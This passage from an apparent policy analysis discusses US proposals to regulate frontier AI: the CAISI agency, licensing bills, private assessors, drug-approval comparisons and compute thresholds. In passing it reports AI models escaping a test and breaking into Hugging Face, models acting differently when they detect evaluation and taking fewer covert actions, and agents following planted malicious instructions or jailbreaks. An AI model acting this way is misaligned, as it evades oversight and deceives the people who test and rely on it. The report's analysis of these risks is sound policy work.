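- The White House had Burns removed in April 2026 after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director took over in an acting role.
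- In May the Commerce Department deleted its announcement of testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft about a week after posting it, as reported in Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).
- In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to the Wall Street Journal article that ran as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

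The administration has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, two former officials speaking anonymously said that the White House had arranged for the center's leaders to report to it informally, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Some thought this might bring the center more influence and money, while others feared that officials would soften or hide its findings. Trump's "AI Force" has become a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will keep decisions secret.

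Some public work has continued. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 shows what the public loses when the reports stop. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which it had built privately with universities and other agencies. In simulations, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. NIST's release, *CAISI Evaluation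 of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates", but researchers could still use the test results without accepting that claim.

All of this happened to CAISI when it had no regulatory power and no statute of its own, so keeping it weak did not protect it from politics. The administration could still restrict Anthropic through the Commerce Department's export powers. A statute that required publication and gave the director a fixed term would help somewhat. The objection is more serious for a body that can block models at its own discretion, especially if the president can fire its head at will.

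### Capture and compliance costs

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Ball expects it, drawing on public choice economics, which studies officials and lobbyists as people with their own interests. In a technical field, the companies know more than the regulator, so officials have to rely on them to understand the risks. After years of dealing with the same people, officials tend to adopt the companies' views. Even without bribery, the rules then drift toward what suits the companies.

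Ball is at least as worried about other lobbies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all press a central regulator to hold back products that compete with them, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's output. This is a good argument against a general AI regulator, but a much weaker one against a body that deals only with weapons, hacking and loss of control, which a bar association would have little reason to lobby.

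There is little direct evidence about regulatory capture in AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study, and the experts mostly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized certain goals. Interviews about experts' fears cannot show how an agency would behave.

A recent case suggests that companies may be able to influence the Commerce Department, where most of the bills would put the new regulator. Lau and colleagues, citing New York Times reporting, write that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the sequence of events does not prove that Nvidia influenced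 it.

A related worry is that many compliance costs do not fall in proportion to a company's size. If auditors, safety reports and the staff to manage them cost $20 million a year, they would take up 0.6% of the budget of a company spending $3.3 billion a year on AI, but a fifth of the budget of a startup spending $100 million. Ball adds that a fixed technical threshold will cover smaller companies as the technology gets cheaper. A spending test, like the one in the FRONTIER Act's definition of a "very large" developer, avoids most of this problem, but it may exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

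### When AI executives ask for regulation

Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Supporters of regulation cite these requests as evidence from people who know the technology. Skeptics see them as attempts by established companies to burden their rivals.

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but distrusts his proposals. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, labs in democratic countries to adopt common rules, and the US to coordinate with China. Karpf argues that each proposal would benefit Anthropic, partly because it already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

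An executive's request for regulation is by itself hardly any evidence of whether he is sincere or seeking protection from competitors, because either motive could lead him to make it. A sincere executive would adopt the safeguards he believed in and then ask the government to require them of everyone, while one seeking protection would ask for rules his company already met because complying would cost his competitors more.

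If an executive supported a rule that hurt his own company more than its rivals, and kept supporting it when it was close to passing, his support would be hard to explain as an attempt to gain protection from competition. Anthropic has committed to accepting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors do, which is some evidence of sincerity, but it can change its mind. OpenAI's call for a stronger CAISI would require very little of the company, since taxpayers would pay and testing would remain voluntary. Altman's retreat from licensing by 2025 fits the cynical view that his support was self-interested, though he may also have changed his mind or noticed that the politics had changed.

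If the executives are sincere, their worry is evidence about the danger, because they see models before the public does, but it doesn't support their choice of remedy. If they want protection, Congress should scrutinize the details of their proposals, though the danger could still be real.

### The benefits that limits would delay

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, responded to Sanders and Casar's bill by arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He argued that a ban would give up benefits that are already tangible, even though many of the worst risks are still speculative. This argument is strongest against a ban, which was ITIF's target, because a permanent ban could lose some of the benefits for good.

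This argument does not transfer easily to an agency. In the same statement, Castro said that safety research, testing and security work should continue alongside development, and that Congress should keep strengthening them. An office that only tests models does not delay their release. If it can also hold models back, the harm from delay depends on how long it holds them and how many it covers. Sacks has warned, correctly, that overzealous testing would slow deployment whoever ran it, which is a reason to set deadlines. Releasing a model a month late delays most of its benefits by a month, but patients who die during that month lose any benefit they would have received.

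### Ball's alternative to an agency

Ball's own proposal would have private bodies regulate AI developers. The government would authorize and oversee several of these bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and receive a certificate. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

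He expects them to adopt new technology faster than a government agency would, and to raise money from philanthropists without waiting for Congress. He also thinks companies would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them. But he acknowledges that, by most accounts, the US and British government institutes had recruited able people.

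The weak point is that joining is voluntary, so a reckless company could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. The reward for joining also has little to do with loss of control. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped a test and began defrauding people, so a company mainly worried about an accident like the Hugging Face breach would gain less from joining.

Competition could also favor lenient assessors, since developers would choose who certified them. Ball includes safeguards against this, but Karpf thinks private oversight fails without government force behind it. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He argues that bank supervisors can do a similar job because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. He also expects that evaluators who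 earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, but government inspectors would face the same temptation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) identifies the same dependence in today's system, where safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. The FRONTIER Act would combine the two approaches by requiring private assessments, but the office licensing the assessors would still need enough experts to recognize a bad assessment.

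## Government approval before training or release

Under prior approval, or licensing, a developer may not train or release a covered model until the government permits it. This is the strongest routine power that a federal AI body could have. Sanders and Casar's bill would introduce full prior approval. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require testing but set no pass mark, and the FRONTIER Act would have the government license private assessors instead of models.

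### How prior approval works

A regulator cannot examine every piece of AI software, so the law must specify which systems need approval. The criterion can be training compute, capability or company size.

Before training, there is no model to test, so a developer's application can only describe matters such as data center security, the tests planned during training and the results from smaller models. Before release, the developer can submit the finished model, the training records and its own test results. A review before release is therefore better informed, but it comes too late to prevent damage by a model that is still inside the company, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

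Government staff, a private laboratory or the developer then tests the model, and the regulator compares the results with a standard. The standard is the hardest part to write. A rule might forbid models that give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, but officials would still have to decide how much help is substantial and which experiments could measure it.

If the model falls short, the regulator can refuse it, ask for better safeguards and test again, or allow a narrower release, such as to vetted customers only. The law also has to cover changes after approval, because developers keep training their models, connect them to new tools and let customers adapt them. The regulator couldn't review every change, but if no changes needed approval, a company could get a weak version approved and then make it more capable.

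### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, unless Congress approved a different definition proposed by the department.

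A developer's duties would begin when it took steps to start a training run. It would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data, weights and design details. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the model, which includes selling access to it or publishing its weights. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, a large sum, but perhaps not enough to deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model.

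The program would run classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Congress Docket lists the incidents that count: loss of control, the risk that an adversary turns the system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, significant erosion of civil liberties or markets, and scheming, in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators. Testers would have to use methods of getting around a model's safeguards that are at least as good as those expected in the real world. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

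After that, a developer that had cooperated could release the model without violating the bill, whatever the report found. It could publish the weights the next day even if the testers had concluded that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The bill also leaves unclear whether the tests must be finished before release. If taking part means only handing over materials, a developer could release a model before anyone had tested it. If it means waiting for the report, the department could delay the release indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing.

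The bill is just as vague about later changes to a system. A company that "substantially modifies" an advanced system counts as a developer and would have to join the program itself, but the bill does not define "substantially modifies". It also does not specify when the original developer must bring an updated model back for testing.

These gaps make more sense if the program is mainly a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, including:

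- standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results,
- ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically,
- any new office, agency or funding that the permanent system would need.

The program would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill mentions nationalization as one of them. If the program opened on day 90, its staff would have at most 270 days to test models and write the recommendation. They would update the recommendation every year until the program expired after seven years.

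Testing first and licensing later is sensible when nobody has agreed on a standard. But for at least a year, and probably much longer, the program could discover a dangerous model and be unable to stop its release. If the department collected weights from every frontier developer, a thief who got into its systems could also steal the most valuable files of several companies at once. Testing on the developers' premises would reduce this risk.

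As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee. But the idea has support beyond the bill's sponsors, since a legislative framework from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Republican, includes an Energy Department program with the same name.

### A charter for the company and approval for each model

After an initial pause, Sanders and Casar's bill would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to get a charter from the new department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Each model would also need approval before deployment (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The bill's definition of advanced AI starts at a tenth of the compute in S. 2938.

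The charter requirement would give the department control over training as well as release, because a company without a charter could not develop advanced AI. Chartered companies would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Inspectors could therefore examine an internal prototype like the one in the Hugging Face incident, even if the company never planned to sell it.

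The department would write most of the standard that models have to meet, but the bill itself bans some capabilities outright. According to Scripps News, these include what Casar called "AI building AI", help with designing nuclear or biological weapons, and attempts to deceive people or escape their control.

The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, does describe existing models as able to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. But Casar also promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT".

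Both statements can hold only if the department reads the bans narrowly or developers can remove the dangerous abilities. But training a model to refuse a request usually leaves the underlying ability in place, and a jailbreak or further training can make it accessible again. The ability to deceive is even harder to remove, since any model that can write convincing fiction can also write convincing lies. The department would reject practically every capable model if it counted every ability a model had. If it counted only what a model does with its safeguards on, it would have to judge how well the safeguards work, which outright bans were supposed to make unnecessary.

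A company that broke the rules could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology to be destroyed, and decision-makers who acted recklessly could go to prison. Even after approving a model, the department could order it disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

A company would take the threat of losing its charter much more seriously than a daily fine, but the penalty might be too severe to use. If hospitals and banks relied on a company's models, officials would hesitate to close the company over anything short of a disaster, so the department would need smaller penalties as well.

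### Licensing the assessors

The FRONTIER Act would not require government approval of models. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report, including the results of its risk assessments, by the time it released a new or substantially modified model. A knowingly false statement in the report could cost up to $1 million per day. Large developers, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

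To qualify as very large, a developer must also have more than $5 billion in revenue over the same three years. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the government. The assessor would check whether the company did what its framework promised, as an auditor does, and also judge whether those promises were good enough. Its work would include models that the company uses only internally.

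To get a license, an assessor would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and procedure for getting problems fixed. The under secretary would have to find that the assessor is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. An assessor would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Assessors would therefore have a strong reason to report the problems they find.

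Developers would have to give assessors unredacted records and access to staff and systems. An assessor would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor would have another seven days to judge whether that response was adequate.

The assessor applies a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

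Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities to within a factor of three, so two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions. The bill also gives no common unit for comparing deaths with economic gains, or period over which to count them.

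A less obvious flaw is that the test compares total benefits with total risk, so a model can pass without a safeguard that would be worth its cost. In the example, a $100 million safeguard that halved the 1% risk would avoid $5 billion in expected losses, yet the model passes without it. The more useful a model is, the more danger the test permits. The test also counts all benefits but only catastrophic harms, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A thousand deaths in a thousand separate incidents would not count against the model. The under secretary could correct some of these problems by requiring particular safeguards in the rules for developers' frameworks.

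An assessor could not block a model it found inadequate. The bill would fine developers for refusing access or failing to file reports, but not for failing the benefit test. The under secretary's rules would, however, have to specify when fixes become mandatory. The bill also does not require an assessor to examine a new model before release.

If an assessor determines that a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The secretary can then consider an emergency order to stop the model. The 72 hours run from the assessor's determination, so an assessor could take three weeks to reach one and still meet the deadline.

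The bill handles changes better than S. 2938 does. Publishing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a significant feature could count as a substantial modification, which would require a new public report. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the assessor would have seven days to report it.

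The assessors' legal immunity seems too generous. They could not be sued over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would take on the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity leaves losing a license as the main penalty for carelessness, and with only two or three assessors in the market, the under secretary might not dare to revoke one. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report on that market every year.

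### What drug approval can and cannot teach

Advocates of AI licensing mention the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model more often than any other agency. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to show the FDA that new drugs were safe. Under that law, a manufacturer could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within a set time. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, and required substantial evidence that the drug works.

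The FDA now reviews a new drug twice, before human trials and before sale. A company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials. If the agency does not object within 30 days, the trials can begin. They usually start with a few dozen people and end with several hundred to about 3,000. The company pays for the trials and submits the data, and FDA scientists check the analysis. For a drug with a new active ingredient, a standard review takes about a year from submission. If the FDA refuses approval, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can try again.

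The FDA sorts later changes by risk. A major change in manufacturing needs approval in advance, while a minor one can go in an annual report. AI regulators could do the same, requiring approval before a developer publishes a model's weights but only a note in a report when the developer fixes a formatting bug.

The tests themselves are much less alike. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. The calculation works because the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. To be equally confident that an AI agent would cause a serious incident in fewer than one in a million tasks, a regulator would need about three million test runs without a serious incident. Even those would prove little if real users gave the agent different tasks or attackers searched for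 the one request that makes it fail. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

The FDA also approves a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, which lets it weigh specific benefits against specific harms. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and the same skill at finding software flaws helps a hospital protect its network and a criminal break into it. A regulator can approve an AI product for reading mammograms much as it approves a drug, but it would have to guess at millions of uses to approve the general model underneath.

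Models also differ from drugs in how they can be recalled. A drug company can withdraw a bad batch, and any remaining pills eventually expire. Recalling a model is even easier if it runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. But once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy forever and remove its safeguards. Regulators can't undo a mistaken approval to publish weights, which justifies a stricter test for publishing them than for selling access to the model.

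Nuclear licensing fits AI better in one respect. A reactor can harm its neighbors before its operator sells any electricity, so the operator needs permission before starting it up, and an AI model could similarly cause harm before its release. But AI developers have no equivalent of the well-understood physics that reactor engineers use in their calculations.

### The 2023 objections

Altman's call for a licensing agency drew two detailed replies in the same year. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, doubted that licensing was technically or institutionally feasible, because the agency would need standards that did not exist and expertise the government lacked. They also warned that licensing could shield the biggest companies from competition, and that aims such as safety, privacy and openness would conflict once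 officials had to write rules.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected to the goal of licensing as well as the method. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that licensing could keep powerful models out of the wrong hands only if it covered nearly everyone able to build one, a group that was growing as costs fell. They also argued that it would leave the world dependent on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one could spread to thousands of products. They preferred strengthening the defenses an attacker would have to get through.

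Their argument is convincing against licensing meant to keep a capability scarce forever, but weaker against licensing meant to buy time. If the largest developers reach a dangerous capability a year before everyone else, delaying the release of their models for some months could give software companies time to fix the flaws those models can find. The early access in Trump's June order is based on a similar idea, though it is voluntary.

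### What testing can establish now

The objection that the government lacks standards and expertise is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023. In mid-2023 the US government had no office that tested frontier models. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, hacking, software engineering and how well the safeguards resisted attack. Outside testing before release is clearly practical, and the British institute's more recent findings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show that it finds real flaws.

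Measures of capability have also improved. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rated models by the length of the tasks they could complete in half of their attempts. It defined a task's length as the time skilled people need to do it. The length models could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A regulator could use this scale to decide which models need a closer look, but the scale does not measure whether a capable model is safe.

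Developers of early models could easily argue that their models were safe because they were not capable enough to do serious damage. That argument has become harder to make. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer in that position has to show that its safeguards will hold and that the model will behave well when unobserved, which are both much harder to test than whether a model is incapable of serious damage.

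Models' ability to recognize tests also makes safety testing less reliable. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, found that leading models could often tell test transcripts from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. Later that year, OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in ordinary use. An alarming result is more trustworthy, so today's tests give a regulator better grounds for refusing a model than for certifying one as safe.

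Testing can also be dangerous. To learn the full extent of what a model can do, testers have to switch off some of its restraints, as OpenAI had done when its models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. A government laboratory running such tests on every company's most capable models would need better containment than OpenAI had.

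## How training compute is counted and where thresholds are set

S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act, and Sanders and Casar's bill all define frontier models by training compute. A developer can count the operations used to train a model from the size of the model and its training data, or from the machines that trained it.

### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To process one token, it uses each weight (also called a parameter) in one multiplication and one addition, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about 4 more. This gives the standard estimate:

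training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in California's law and most of the federal bills.

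When a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the formula should count only those weights, because the idle ones do no arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who counted all of them would get 6 × 10^25, overstating the compute 18-fold and wrongly placing the model above the EU threshold.

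### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no information about the model:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Meta reported between 38% and 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, so 40% is a fair assumption for a well-run project. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, 100,000 chips would then perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 10^25 in just under three days. With 10,000 chips, this would take about 290 days and 29 days, respectively.

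The two methods should roughly agree, and for Llama they do. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At 40% utilization, that comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% more than the count from the model. Part of the gap probably comes from wasted work. Meta's engineers recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, and after a crash the chips have to repeat everything since the last saved copy.

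A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Chips of that generation run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an outsider who assumes the wrong precision will be off by about a factor of two. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers choose their method, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. This tolerance is sensible for most models, but a developer reporting 9 × 10^24 operations could be above the EU threshold.

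### What a large run costs

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 estimated that training Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million, based on cloud rental prices. Divided by the chip-hours Meta used, that is about $5.50 per chip-hour. DeepSeek assumed $2 per chip-hour when it published the cost of its own model.

A 10^26 run at 40% utilization takes about 69 million chip-hours and would cost roughly $140 million at DeepSeek's rate or $380 million at the rate implied by the Stanford estimate. A 10^25 run would cost a tenth as much, $14 million to $38 million, which many startups can raise.

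These figures cover only the final run. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for V3 left out its earlier research and experiments, which can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work rather than for the final training runs of models it released.

### What goes into the total

After the initial training run, developers fine-tune a model on narrower data, use reinforcement learning to reward successful answers, and often train it on text generated by another model. A statute has to specify which of this work counts toward a compute threshold.

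The House text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". California's law has nearly the same wording. The Senate bill S. 2938 refers only to the computing power with which a system "was trained", so it is unclear whether later modifications count. A recital in the EU's AI Act (an explanatory passage before the binding articles) counts the compute used for everything meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

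Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the original run, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. It also abandons an early attempt that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The original run alone is below 10^26. Under the FRONTIER Act's rule the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the bill covers the model. Under the EU's rule the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and adding the abandoned attempt would make it 1.4 × 10^26. Under S. 2938 the company could argue that only the original run's 8 × 10^25 FLOP counts.

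Reinforcement learning used to add little to training compute, but xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. The amount counted depends heavily on whether it includes answers that the developer throws away. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model writes eight answers of equal length and the developer trains on the best one, the total is 22 FLOP per parameter for each token in that answer. Leaving out the seven rejected answers reduces the total to 8. The FRONTIER Act's wording seems to include all eight answers, since producing them is part of reinforcement learning, but a rule should settle the point.

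Caputo doubted in early 2025 that the EU's threshold would cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, unless regulators interpreted "cumulative" compute quite broadly. The recital removes much of that doubt for the reinforcement learning used to produce these models, but it doesn't address the compute they use to answer customers. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU act and Biden's order both left out this compute.

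**Synthetic data and distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can give the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU recital counts the compute used to generate the training data, but it is much less clear whether the compute used to train the large model also counts. The FRONTIER Act mentions neither. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

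**Failed runs.** A compute count based on the model normally leaves out discarded work, while one based on hardware use includes it unless someone subtracts it. Leaving it out makes sense if compute is a stand-in for what the finished model can do, because an abandoned run adds nothing to the final weights. The FRONTIER Act complicates this by defining a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. A company whose planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations failed a quarter of the way through has arguably met that definition, even though no frontier model exists.

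If a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars, the result also seems to count as a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act's running total. The startup could then owe the same public report as any other frontier developer. The Commission's guidelines handle this better, because a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

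The bills also differ in which kinds of AI their compute thresholds apply to. The FRONTIER Act covers only "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so it would not cover a specialized biology model, however large. S. 2938 covers any AI system above its threshold.

The version of the FRONTIER Act on Trahan's website misprints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which is 260 operations. The sponsors obviously mean 10^26.

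### The thresholds in law and in bills

The numbers look alike, but crossing them has very different consequences.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Status in early December 2026 | Main consequence | Who can change the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | In force | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | European Commission, up or down |
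| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information and report incidents; fines up to $1 million per violation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Similar duties; fines up to $3 million for repeat violations | Legislature |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 | Bill | No deployment without joining federal testing; fines of at least $1 million a day | Energy secretary proposes; Congress must pass a joint resolution |
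| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Bill | Public reports, with audits and private assessors for bigger companies | Under secretary, upward only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 | Bill | Development pause, then approval before deployment | AI secretary, every year |

Sanders and Casar's bill therefore combines the lower compute threshold with the harshest consequence. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, is above the bill's threshold. Unless the bill exempts older models, a graduate student who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B during the pause would break federal law.

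The tenfold difference between the two thresholds matters less if the industry keeps growing as it has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of frontier systems. At that rate, the leading developers would go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months, so the choice of threshold mostly determines how many companies behind them are covered.

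### Who can move the line

Ball's point that a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies is a reason to raise the threshold over time. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

Biden's executive order left revisions of its compute threshold to the Commerce Department. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left them to a state agency.

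The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The under secretary has to review it at least every two years and publish the reasons for the decision. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

This restriction conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The under secretary is supposed to choose the number that best covers models posing catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the under secretary would need to lower the number to meet those criteria, but could only leave it unchanged or ask Congress for a new law. The restriction reasonably assures a startup planning a training run that officials cannot extend the rules to it halfway through, but the sponsors could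 have given that assurance with a notice period, which the bill already has.

Annual adjustment by a secretary, as in Sanders and Casar's bill, would keep up with the technology much better. At the growth rate Ansari gives, frontier training runs become four times larger in one year and 16 times larger in two. But one official could then expose hundreds more developers to the law's criminal penalties by changing the threshold's exponent. Requiring the secretary to publish reasons and give several months' notice would reduce that risk while still allowing the threshold to be lowered.

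Of the federal bills, S. 2938 makes its definition the hardest to change. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, including one that dropped compute, but it would take effect only after both chambers approved it and the president signed the resolution or Congress overrode a veto. That is no easier than passing an ordinary law, though the secretary's proposal would give Congress a text to vote on.

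### Adding the company's size

A threshold based only on compute would put the same duties on a university consortium and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The FRONTIER Act therefore reserves yearly audits for large developers and private assessors for very large ones. The cutoffs, counted over the previous 36 months, are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending for large developers, and $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending for very large ones.

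A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier, and the totals include its affiliates, so Google DeepMind could not avoid the top tier by reporting separately from Alphabet. Spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for them. The company must redo the calculation on the first day of each month.

The spending test exempts most small companies from the expensive duties. At the prices above, a startup could train one model past 10^26 for a few hundred million dollars and stay below both tiers. The under secretary can raise the dollar amounts and the compute threshold but cannot lower either.

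The revenue test is harder to defend. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company like that could spend $20 billion on research and still fall below both tiers because it had sold nothing. It would never need a private assessor, even though the sponsors would presumably most want assessments of developers aiming straight for superintelligence. The rules could include these companies by covering any developer with either high revenue or very high spending.

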